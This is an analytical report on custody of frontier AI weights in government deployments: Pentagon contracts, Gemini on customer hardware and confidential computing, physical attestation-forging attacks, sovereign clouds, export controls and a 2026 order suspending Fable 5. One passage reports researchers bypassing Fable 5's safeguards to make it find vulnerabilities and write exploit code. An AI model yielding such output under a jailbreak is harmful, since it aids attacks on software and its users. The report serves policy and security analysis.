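On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its secret and top-secret networks (IL6 and IL7). The morning release listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Some reports therefore list only seven companies, but the current version of the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight.

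The companies agreed to provide resources for deploying their products on both kinds of network "for lawful operational use". The release does not mention safety stacks, cleared vendor staff or limits on where the models may run. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its February terms to every AI company, but nothing in the release indicates that any other company accepted them or that OpenAI's own May agreement kept them. Two months later, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in a letter that the department was not telling Congress and the public how it uses these tools.

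The release also leaves out where the weights are. The Pentagon's Emil Michael gave a partial clue by sorting the suppliers into open-source companies, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies, in a CNBC interview quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Custody probably differs between them:

- Nvidia has published open models, and Reflection is a newer company that also works on open ones. If the Pentagon uses these, it can keep its own readable copies without raising any question of secrecy.
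- Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run clouds for government customers. They may be hosting other companies' weights, as Amazon did with Claude, as well as offering models of their own.
- OpenAI, Google and xAI have closed models to protect. OpenAI's are probably with Amazon. Google has its own cloud and can also put Gemini on hardware the customer owns. The announcement gives no indication of who hosts xAI's Grok.

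This sorting is an inference from what the companies sell. SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which products the contracts cover, and Nvidia's contract, for instance, could be mostly for chips. A signed contract also doesn't mean that a model is running. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies already had authorization for the classified networks, and Pentagon spokespersons did not reply to its questions. Users may well have had access to fewer than eight new models in the months after the announcement, and some of the eight companies may be delivering the same model.

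Michael said the dispute with Anthropic had taught the department that relying on a single partner was "irresponsible". Having several suppliers weakens OpenAI's main remedy, terminating its contract, and gives any developer that objects to a use less leverage. In February, a supplier that terminated its contract could have left the Pentagon without a leading model on its secret networks for months. Once Gemini and Grok are running beside ChatGPT, the department can move much of the work to them.

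## Google's Gemini on customer-owned hardware and encryption that hides weights from the host

Google, one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements, also sells its closed Gemini models as a product that runs inside the customer's own building. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their premises. OpenAI's Los Alamos project, announced a few months earlier, was a custom job for one laboratory, whereas Google publishes a parts list, documentation and standard terms. Google also uses encryption to stop the machine's owner from reading the weights on it. Nobody involved in the Los Alamos project has described similar encryption there.

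### The connected and air-gapped versions

Google Distributed Cloud is Google's cloud software, packaged to run outside Google's data centres. It comes in a connected version, which keeps a permanent link to Google, and an air-gapped version, which has none. Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version on August 27, 2025, and was then in preview on the connected version, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

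| | Connected | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One Dell server that the customer buys to Google's exact specification | Racks that Google's hardware partners deliver after a site survey |
| Who runs Gemini | Google, mostly from a distance | Google, under a "Google-Operated" contract |
| Gemini models | 2.5 Flash; newer Flash models in preview | 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro on Google's launch list; newer Flash models since |
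| How new software arrives | Download from Google | Portable drive |
| How Google can stop the model | End the connection that keeps it running | Act through whoever operates it on site, or invoke the contract |

Customers of the connected version buy a 113-kilogram server with eight Nvidia H200 chips and two Intel Xeon processors, the only configuration Google supports. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer is responsible for buying, installing and maintaining the hardware, while Google supplies, installs and manages the software. A Google technician has to visit the site for setup.

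After that, the server has to stay in contact with Google through what Google Cloud calls a "heartbeat", a continuing exchange that lets Google verify the machine's software environment. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the heartbeat resumes. Google therefore has almost as much control over this copy as over its online service, even though it doesn't own the machine. The requirement makes the model less reliable for the customer, since a damaged cable can take it offline, and it prevents secret networks from using this version.

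The connection also casts some doubt on Google's promise that all of the customer's data stays on the local network. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* lists a "recitation check service" among the traffic that the customer's firewall must let through to Google. Google usually uses "recitation" to mean output that repeats existing text at length. The server might send only fingerprints of the text, but Google doesn't explain what it sends.

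The connected version's documentation lists only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a preview of the latest Flash models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Theft of a Flash model would hurt Google less than theft of its best model. The air-gapped version may expose more, because Google listed Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its flagship, among the models available at launch.

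Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes downloading the software on a connected machine, carrying it across on a portable drive and checking the file's fingerprint before installing it. The fingerprint check does not keep the contents secret. The page covers the platform in general, and Google may deliver Gemini's weights differently.

Three Singapore agencies are the best-documented government customers. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific reported that the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT), GovTech and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency would be among the first in the world to get Gemini on the air-gapped version. CSIT said in Google's announcement that it had helped validate the deployment and looked forward to building AI agents for national security work. The agencies described plans, so their statements are better evidence that they have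 access to Gemini than that they are using it.

Shirodkar (2025) wrote in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that Google's air-gapped product was authorized for US Secret and Top Secret missions and that Gemini was available on it. Shirodkar named no agency using it.

### What Google's contract asks of the customer

Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* let a customer license and operate much of the platform's other software itself, but offer Gemini only as a service that Google operates, a "Google-Operated Solution". The customer has no licence to the model and may not download any part of it. The terms leave "Google-Operated Solution" to the main agreement to define, so it is unclear whether Google employees or a partner's staff would run Gemini inside a ministry.

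The customer still has a long list of security duties that cover Google's models:

- It must limit access to a reasonable number of people who need it to deploy or maintain the service.
- It must control who can copy or modify the models, with measures such as access logs and restrictions on external drives.
- It must keep the machines in secured rooms, escort visitors and track who has custody of the hardware.
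- It must tell Google promptly about a breach and cooperate with Google's investigation.
- It must delete the models when the contract ends.

This contract requires the customer to notify Google if somebody steals the weights, while FedRAMP has no such rule. At least in these clauses, the contract doesn't require proof of deletion. Google can immediately suspend the customer's use of its models if the customer doesn't meet these duties.

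The duties suggest that Google doesn't rely on encryption alone, since it would have less need to regulate who may copy its models if it were certain that nobody on the customer's side could read them. But the clauses cover all of Google's closed models on the platform, including translation and speech models that may have weaker protection than Gemini.

The terms also establish who owns a retrained model, which nobody has explained for o3 at Los Alamos. If a customer retrains a Google model on its own data, Google owns the result but may not use it or look at it, even after the contract ends. The customer must delete both the retrained model and the original when the contract ends, so a ministry that spent years adapting a Google model to its files would lose that work if it changed supplier. The terms don't specify whether customers can retrain Gemini itself.

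### How confidential computing works

An ordinary server can only use model weights in unencrypted form. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that the weights are unencrypted both in the host's memory and as they cross the machine's internal connections. Anyone with enough privileges or physical access can read them there, even if the server's disk is encrypted.

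Confidential computing closes this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the machine. The usual design works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its premises and keeps the key.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a sealed-off computer running inside the physical one. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system never receives. Intel calls its version of the technology TDX.
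3. The GPUs, the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic, start in a matching protected mode. They encrypt their traffic with the processor, and in Blackwell servers also their traffic with each other.
4. The processor and the GPUs produce attestations. These are signed reports that the hardware is genuine and that the software has a particular fingerprint. Phala, which makes software for this purpose, can include a one-time challenge in the report so that nobody can reuse an old one.
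5. A key service that the developer trusts checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the version it approved. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key through a channel that ends inside the confidential machine.
6. The confidential machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them onto the GPUs. Users send prompts and receive answers, and the host's administrators see neither the weights nor the key.

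Google has confirmed that in the connected version, its models run in confidential virtual machines, with attestation over the internet. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that the purpose is to protect "model weights and prompt data in use". Google's setup documents don't describe how the key reaches the machine, so the key release described above follows the standard design and may differ from Google's.

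During installation, the customer gives Google access keys for an Intel service that supplies certificates for the customer's processors. Google needs these certificates to check the attestations. The keys play no role in decrypting the weights.

An attestation identifies a chip and the software running on it, but it doesn't show where the chip is or who has physical access to it.

### Who holds the key behind an air gap

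The heartbeat can't cross an air gap, so something inside the customer's building has to control the key's release. Google hasn't published what that is. In its launch announcement, Google says the platform supports Intel's and Nvidia's confidential computing, and its terms for the air-gapped version don't mention keys to the models.

Google could put a key service on a separate locked device in the same building, controlled by whoever operates Gemini there. It could also tie the key to particular processors before they ship, so that no other machine can decrypt the file. Giving the ministry the key would be simplest, but then the encryption would protect the weights only from outsiders. Google insists on operating Gemini itself, so this last arrangement is unlikely.

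Each of these gives Google less control than the heartbeat does. A local key service can store the chipmaker's certificates in advance and check attestations offline, but somebody has to bring in an update before it can reject a compromised processor that the chipmaker has revoked. Google also can't withdraw a key remotely, so an uncooperative customer might be able to keep the model running, as Los Alamos could with o3.

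The Pentagon's cloud rules add a complication, because DISA wants an agency to have exclusive control of the keys to its own data. Google could comply by using separate keys for the data and the weights. The agency would then have to accept, on a secret network, a sealed component that its own administrators can't look into. That would be awkward for security officials, whose job is to inspect such networks.

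### What the protection costs in speed

Encryption slows a model down, which until recently was a good reason not to use it. Two sets of measurements from 2026 give quite different figures for the slowdown.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two fairly small models for Mozilla on a single H100 chip in Google's cloud. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, tested much larger models on up to eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

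| Test | Chips | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, models of 7 and 30 billion parameters | One H100 | 15% and 17% less output; 22% and 28% longer wait for the first token |
| Asad and Grunseid, 8-billion-parameter model on unmodified software | One B200 | 34% to 39% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, 229-billion-parameter model on tuned software | Four B200s | About 1.5% less output |
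| The same model on tuned software | Eight B200s | About 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | 10% to 13% slower |

The H100 output figures are recalculated. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower machine's output, which gives a larger loss than the usual measure.

Most of the difference between the tests probably comes from software. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction from the processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode, and a model needs many instructions to produce each token. Software that bundles these instructions and copies results in the background removes nearly all of this delay. Most of the remaining delay comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which slows some workloads more than others. With short answers, the performance loss on eight GPUs reached about 14%.

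Confidential.ai has an interest in reporting low overhead, but its employees published the bad results along with the good ones and compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. Their figure of 1% to 3% is believable for a competent team. A customer that installs standard software without tuning it should expect considerably higher overhead.

The two studies cover large models only if they fit in one server. Asad and Grunseid also ran a model of 397 billion parameters on eight chips, but they didn't measure models spread over several servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, slightly less than the download size of Kimi K3, so a model as large as K3 would need chips with more memory or a second server. Neither study tested the eight H200s in Google's own specification. Those have about 1.1 terabytes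 in total, which also limits the size of the Gemini model Google can offer on a single machine.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In late 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can forge the signed reports on which all this depends. Using a device that observes traffic between a processor and its memory, they extracted the secret attestation key from an Intel server with all its security updates installed. With that key, they could sign a report claiming that a machine was protected when it wasn't. They also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running work with no protection, and extracted secrets from a protected machine on AMD's newest server chips.

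The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that the new attack works on the current type of memory, while two similar attacks from the same period, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type.

The key service relies almost entirely on the report, so a forged one could lead it to send the key to an unprotected machine, whose owner could then read the weights. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this against Gemini, but the server Google specifies has Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer memory, the same combination from which Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key. Google may have added defences that it hasn't described.

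Intel and AMD published advisories and said that their products are not meant to stop attacks that require physical access. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix. Intel told the researchers that a software update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. The weakness exists because the chipmakers deliberately gave up some protections from older PC chips so that servers could encrypt far more memory. A proper repair will probably require new hardware.

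As Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, this attack requires the attacker to have compromised the core of the machine's operating system as well as having physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a different attack that uses software alone to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors. Google's connected version runs on Intel, so that result doesn't apply to it directly.

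### Why it matters who owns the building

The chipmakers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud, where confidential computing protects a customer's data from the cloud company's software and most of its staff, while the company controls physical access to the servers. Chuang and colleagues note that server chips rely on the operator for physical security, but that many people use them because they don't trust the operator.

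When Gemini runs on customer-owned hardware, encryption protects the customer's prompts well, because the customer trusts its own premises. It protects Google's weights less well, because the customer controls physical access to the server and is also the party that isn't supposed to read them. The customer can have the server to itself for as long as it likes, and it can buy an identical one to practise on. It also has full administrator control of the machine before Google installs its software, because Google asks the customer to run a hardware check with those privileges.

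The defences that Chuang and colleagues recommend don't fit this case very well. They include confirming that a machine is in a trusted data centre before sending it secrets, and accepting only processors on a list. Google already collects the identification numbers of each customer's server, which could help it refuse unknown machines. But Google should worry about the approved machine itself, because it is on the customer's premises. AWS will face the same difficulty with Claude in customers' data centres.

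### Protection against administrators, insiders and states

Encryption that hides weights from the host is a good defence against a curious administrator. Someone with ordinary privileged access to an unprotected server might copy the weights in an afternoon with standard tools. If the machine is a properly configured confidential one, that person gets an encrypted file and would have to tamper with the hardware or find a software flaw to read it. Most people who would glance at a readable file won't do either. The speed penalty can be as low as a few per cent, so a developer has little reason to leave the protection off.

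A determined insider is harder to stop. The fall in equipment costs matters most here, because $170,000 would deter many individuals and $1,000 would not. The attack still takes unusual skill, control of the operating system and time alone with the machine, so locked rooms, cameras and a rule against working alone protect the weights as much as the encryption does. Outsiders may also have access, since Google's parts list for the connected server includes three years of on-site repair, and resellers such as Cirrascale also offer Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. Google would notice a long interruption on the connected version, but a power cut would look much the same.

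This encryption can delay theft by a capable state, but a developer shouldn't count on it to prevent one. An intelligence agency could afford the more expensive equipment, and a government that hosts the machine already has physical access to it. Gekker and colleagues conclude that threats from states exceed what any single AI company can handle alone. Tamper-resistant modules designed to hold weights might eventually protect them better. For now, Google depends on its contract and on the customer's wish to keep receiving new models. These give a friendly government decent reason not to steal the weights, but they don't stop a hostile intelligence service from recruiting someone inside that government.

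## Deployments under foreign governments and national clouds

A foreign government that uses an American model depends on the US government as well as the supplier, because Washington can forbid the supplier to serve it. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's two newest models, and customers worldwide lost access the same day. European governments had already begun ordering AI services that their sellers call "sovereign". The word can mean that a government's data stays in the country, that a local company runs the machines, or that the weights are in the country too. A ministry that stores all its data at home may therefore still rely on weights held only abroad.

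### OpenAI's models on Germany's Delos Cloud

In September 2025, the German business software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a joint service for public employees that it planned to launch in 2026 (SAP, 2025). The service is to run with the support of Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP planned to expand Delos's infrastructure in Germany to 4,000 GPUs for AI work.

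Contracts from 2024 determine who does what on the platform. According to Delos Cloud's *Erste Souveräne Cloud-Plattform für die deutsche Verwaltung auf der Zielgeraden* (2024), Delos owns the infrastructure and is responsible for the platform, the German IT company Arvato Systems handles daily operations, and Microsoft supplies the technology. German rules require the operator to be a German company with security-vetted German staff and to process all of the administration's data inside Germany.

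None of this establishes who will hold OpenAI's weights, and SAP's announcement doesn't mention them. OpenAI's models would presumably have to run in Germany, because the German rule covers processing as well as storage, and a model has to process a prompt to answer it. A rule that covered only storage would let a cloud keep documents in Germany and send prompts to a model in another country. The models would probably run on the new GPUs.

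If so, the weights would leave the control of both OpenAI and Microsoft, because Delos owns the machines and Arvato employs the administrators. OpenAI could encrypt the weights against those administrators, as Google does with Gemini on customers' hardware, but the announcement describes no such protection. But German ministries would buy a service from Delos rather than get a copy of the weights, much as US agencies use Claude on Amazon's government cloud.

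In 2024, Delos expected the platform to serve German public bodies from 2025, but it took longer. btw.media reports that Delos opened its second operations centre in January 2026, about four months after the first began running, and that the data centres were still in final preparation for production service.

### Mistral's models for the French state

France has a leading AI developer of its own, Mistral, so it can buy closed models without asking an American company. Two of its arrangements differ in who holds the weights.

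The French civil service began with an experiment in which the government's digital directorate, DINUM, would test Mistral's proprietary models until June 2026 (Ministère de l'économie, *Convention de délégation de gestion*, 2025). The models run on dedicated infrastructure provided with Outscale, a French cloud company. The infrastructure meets SecNumCloud, a French security standard that also requires protection against non-European laws. DINUM agreed to provide a chat assistant using Mistral Medium V3 or later by the end of 2025, and to use the results to guide purchases from mid-2026. The agreement capped the economy ministry's contribution at €129,849.19, which is very little for a national service.

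The weights in this experiment are probably on machines belonging to Outscale, a partner Mistral works with directly, rather than in Mistral's own data centres. The agreement lets DINUM use Mistral's models but doesn't mention giving it a copy of them.

France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026. According to Army Recognition, the agreement runs for three years and the ministry had given formal notice of it on December 16, 2025. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) quotes Mistral as saying that its products would be deployed "on France's own infrastructure". Mistral also said it would fine-tune models on defence data, training them further for particular military tasks. The ministry's defence AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement.

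This is the clearest European case of weights leaving the developer. If ministry staff administer the machines, they can probably copy the weights unless Mistral protects them, and Mistral has not described any protection. Mistral may not mind much, because it publishes the weights of many of its models and a version trained on French defence data is more sensitive for the ministry than for Mistral.

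The agreement also covers the Atomic Energy Commission, whose military division designs France's nuclear warheads. That makes the commission a potential counterpart to Los Alamos, although its right to buy Mistral's products doesn't mean that weapons designers use them.

| | OpenAI for Germany | Mistral for the French civil service | Mistral for the French armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Probably Delos's data centres in Germany | Dedicated infrastructure with Outscale | French state infrastructure |
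| Who operates the machines | Delos and Arvato | Presumably Outscale | Presumably the ministry |
| Who holds the weights besides the developer | Probably Delos | Probably Outscale | Probably the ministry |
| Which government can most easily block new versions | United States | France | France |

### What "sovereign" promises

The promise about jurisdiction is strongest for data. If Delos holds a ministry's files and an American court orders Microsoft to hand them over, Microsoft doesn't have them. The promise is weaker for an American model, because US export law can apply to an American product abroad, covering its "reexport" from one foreign country to another and its "in-country transfer" to a new user or use. Delos might therefore need American permission even to pass OpenAI's weights to another German organisation within Germany.

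Using local staff reassures the ministry because it reduces the number of people a foreign government can give orders to. But OpenAI must then rely on administrators it didn't choose, in a country whose security clearances it can't check itself.

Continued service is the hardest promise to keep. According to european.cloud's *Delos Cloud*, the Delos platform is physically separate from Microsoft and would keep working without software updates in a crisis. This is believable for the model, which can run without its developer, but less reassuring for the cloud around it, which needs regular security fixes. Delos could probably manage without Microsoft for some weeks, but after a year its software would have many publicly known vulnerabilities.

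For its own European cloud, Microsoft promised instead to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European operations, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. A lawsuit can take months, and Microsoft might have to obey the order in the meantime. SAP is also exposed to American pressure, since its shares trade in New York and it has many American customers.

### US export controls on weights

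The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the January 2025 control on closed weights. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a level few if any models had then reached.

The control had large exceptions, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. It did not cover openly published weights or closed models less powerful than the best open one, so every stronger open release would have narrowed its scope. Companies based in the US and certain allied countries could export controlled weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. OpenAI could therefore probably have sent weights to Germany without a licence. The rule also set security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad. After the rule was withdrawn, developers had to negotiate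 such conditions into their contracts.

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but GAO, the US government's audit office, notes that companies had until May 15 to comply. When Commerce announced on May 13 that it would rescind the rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure about some of its provisions.

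The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally ended the earlier rule and confirms that the government had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the change removed 4E091, the export category for AI weights.

Export law no longer has a special category for weights, so a developer probably needs no licence to send them to most allied governments. The law can still restrict them, because weights are probably "technology" in the legal sense and BIS can send a letter requiring a single company to get a licence.

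The same November rule tightened control over the chips a customer needs to run a local copy. It requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the US. Singapore's agencies, which arranged to run Gemini on air-gapped hardware, might therefore need American approval to add more racks. The exception might apply if Google counts as the user of the chips, but probably not if the agency does.

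### The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access by every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

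Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders with access to the other models and the report could check this finding.

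#### Legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

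Both grounds were a poor fit for such a broad order. The regulation deals with particular countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Mayer Brown also says it is new for Commerce to treat a model itself as a controlled item and access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

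Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the part of the order that covered foreigners inside the US. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US can count as exporting it to that person's country. But the rule requires a "release" of the technology, and someone who types a question to Fable never sees its weights, architecture or code.

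Commerce's best answer would probably be that a user could obtain some of Fable's abilities without holding its weights, through distillation, which means training a new model on a large number of Fable's outputs. The essay finds this unconvincing because the same rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

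The order also met opposition outside the law journals. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick, called it a significant new use of export control powers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit began, so the court may never have to decide whether access is an export.

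#### How the controls ended

In a letter on June 26, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter didn't change the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American.

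Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The week before, sources had said the model could return as soon as the following week, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 returned only for the approved organisations, while Anthropic kept negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

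By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Spencer Fane calls the outcome a ceasefire. That seems fair, since Commerce had not given up the power it claimed in June.

### Whether a local copy protects against a cut-off

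Foreign customers can fairly argue that the June order shows the danger of relying on a hosted model. An allied ministry could lose a tool in an evening because of a dispute in Washington that it had no part in. Anthropic said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the order allowed no time to move any of them to something else.

Storing data locally would not have helped, because the order depended on the user's nationality. A German official's prompt was covered wherever the servers were. Copies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds also went offline, and Anthropic had to restore access to them after the controls ended.

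A readable copy on a government's own machines would probably have kept running, because a licence requirement for future exports doesn't undo a past one and Anthropic can't shut down a model on somebody else's isolated network. An encrypted copy might have stopped working. Google's connected version of Gemini depends on regular contact with Google, so an order to Google could disable it almost as quickly as a hosted service. A contract might also require the host to stop using a model if the supplier's government withdrew permission.

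The timing of the June order weakens it as evidence for keeping local copies. Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5's release. Los Alamos received o3 some weeks after OpenAI released it, and the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, so few governments would have had Fable 5 on their own hardware by then. Customers with older Claude models could still use them online. A local copy of an older model would have been useful if the order had covered everything Anthropic sold, and Commerce might issue such an order in a more serious dispute.

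Commerce would also have a stronger legal case for blocking a delivery of weights to Berlin than it had for blocking Berlin's access to a chatbot. According to Harvard Law Review, access to the weights is probably a release of technology, but it is doubtful that answering a prompt is one. A government with a local copy can keep the model it already has, but it still needs American consent, or at least inaction, to get the next one.

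Buying from a domestic developer deals with that problem more directly. On June 19, the French armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest, which lets the ministry use faster, exceptional purchasing procedures. The stated aim, in the Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), is to control the dependencies the ministry accepts. The statement came a week after the American order but doesn't mention it, and France's agreement with Mistral was already six months old. The statement defines defence AI as AI in systems that use or suppress force, so the definition probably excludes an office assistant.

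RUSI, a British defence research institute, expected the June order to strengthen such efforts. It pointed to European Commission plans for home-grown AI and to a group of companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, that intends to build a British frontier model. A country that builds its own model may still need American chips, though an export order won't stop the chips it already has from working.

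### Whether a recallable model is safer

Suppliers can reply that the ability to withdraw or change a model protects the public, including the customer. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 gives this argument some support, although it was about jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) rather than local copies. The company assumes that somebody will eventually find a serious jailbreak, so it keeps users' data for 30 days, looks for misuse, and changes its classifiers when it finds a new technique.

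This works best when the supplier runs the model. Anthropic added its new classifier once, and every customer who returned to Fable 5 got it. If 20 governments had held their own copies, Anthropic would have had to persuade each one to install the update, and a ministry that disliked the extra false alarms could have refused. Open publication is the extreme case. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that developers lose control once the weights are out.

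The June recall is weak evidence that withdrawing a model prevents harm because, by Anthropic's account, less capable models already available could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic opposed the recall and said the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic also didn't need to take the model offline to improve a classifier, which it can normally do while customers keep working. The better argument for recall is that a future flaw could be much worse.

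The importance of being able to recall a model also depends on who uses it. Hundreds of millions of strangers had access to Fable 5, while a classified government system has a limited number of vetted users. Outsiders have few chances to jailbreak that system, so the supplier loses less protection by giving up remote control. But if the government itself is misusing the model, the supplier's ability to withdraw it may be the only outside check, and the government has reason not to want one.

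Each new host adds a risk of theft, which is a stronger reason to avoid local copies. That risk matters most for the newest models, which are also the ones a supplier would most want to be able to withdraw.

A government worried about continuity therefore may not need the newest closed weights. It could use the latest model as a hosted service and keep an older or openly published one on its own machines, tested and ready for work that can't stop. It would lose some capability if the service were cut off, but a theft from its servers would harm the supplier much less. This arrangement is probably good enough for an office assistant, but less so for a military whose operations depend on abilities that only the newest model has.

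## Microsoft's foreign engineers on Pentagon clouds and the risk from host administrators

For nearly ten years, engineers in China helped Microsoft maintain cloud systems that held sensitive Pentagon data. Pentagon rules restricted that data to US persons, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances type in the engineers' commands. Many of these "digital escorts" couldn't tell what the commands did. The US news organisation ProPublica exposed the arrangement in July 2025.

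Nobody has reported a theft of model weights through digital escorting, and ProPublica found no confirmed attack on a government system. But the affair shows that a customer may know little about the people who administer its cloud, and an AI developer may know even less.

### How digital escorting worked

A typical job had four steps:

1. A Microsoft engineer in China filed a ticket to take on a repair.
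2. An escort in the US picked up the ticket.
3. The two met on a video call, and the engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall.
4. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the federal cloud.

The work covered IL4 and IL5 systems, including some holding material that directly supports military operations. ProPublica reported later that month that China-based staff also helped maintain clouds used by parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. The Pentagon had used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so some weights may have been on systems that escorts worked on, though nothing published shows that they were.

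Microsoft hired many of the escorts through staffing companies. One, Insight Global, advertised a job in January 2025 starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a secret-level clearance, and some technical skills were "nice to have". Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that the escorts "would have no idea" if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

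Microsoft had other safeguards. An employee in the US reviewed requests in a process called Lockbox, automated checks scanned code for vulnerabilities, and the system kept logs. Erickson thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the scheme, called the remaining risk minimal. These measures would probably have caught clumsy sabotage, but they are less reassuring against a skilled engineer working for an intelligence service, who would know what the checks looked for.

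Microsoft chose this arrangement because of cost. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with federal officials, said the Pentagon had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud, but that this would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. AI hosts may face similar pressure, since few people can repair the software that runs a very large model across many chips, and not all of them have the required citizenship.

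### How the government came to approve it

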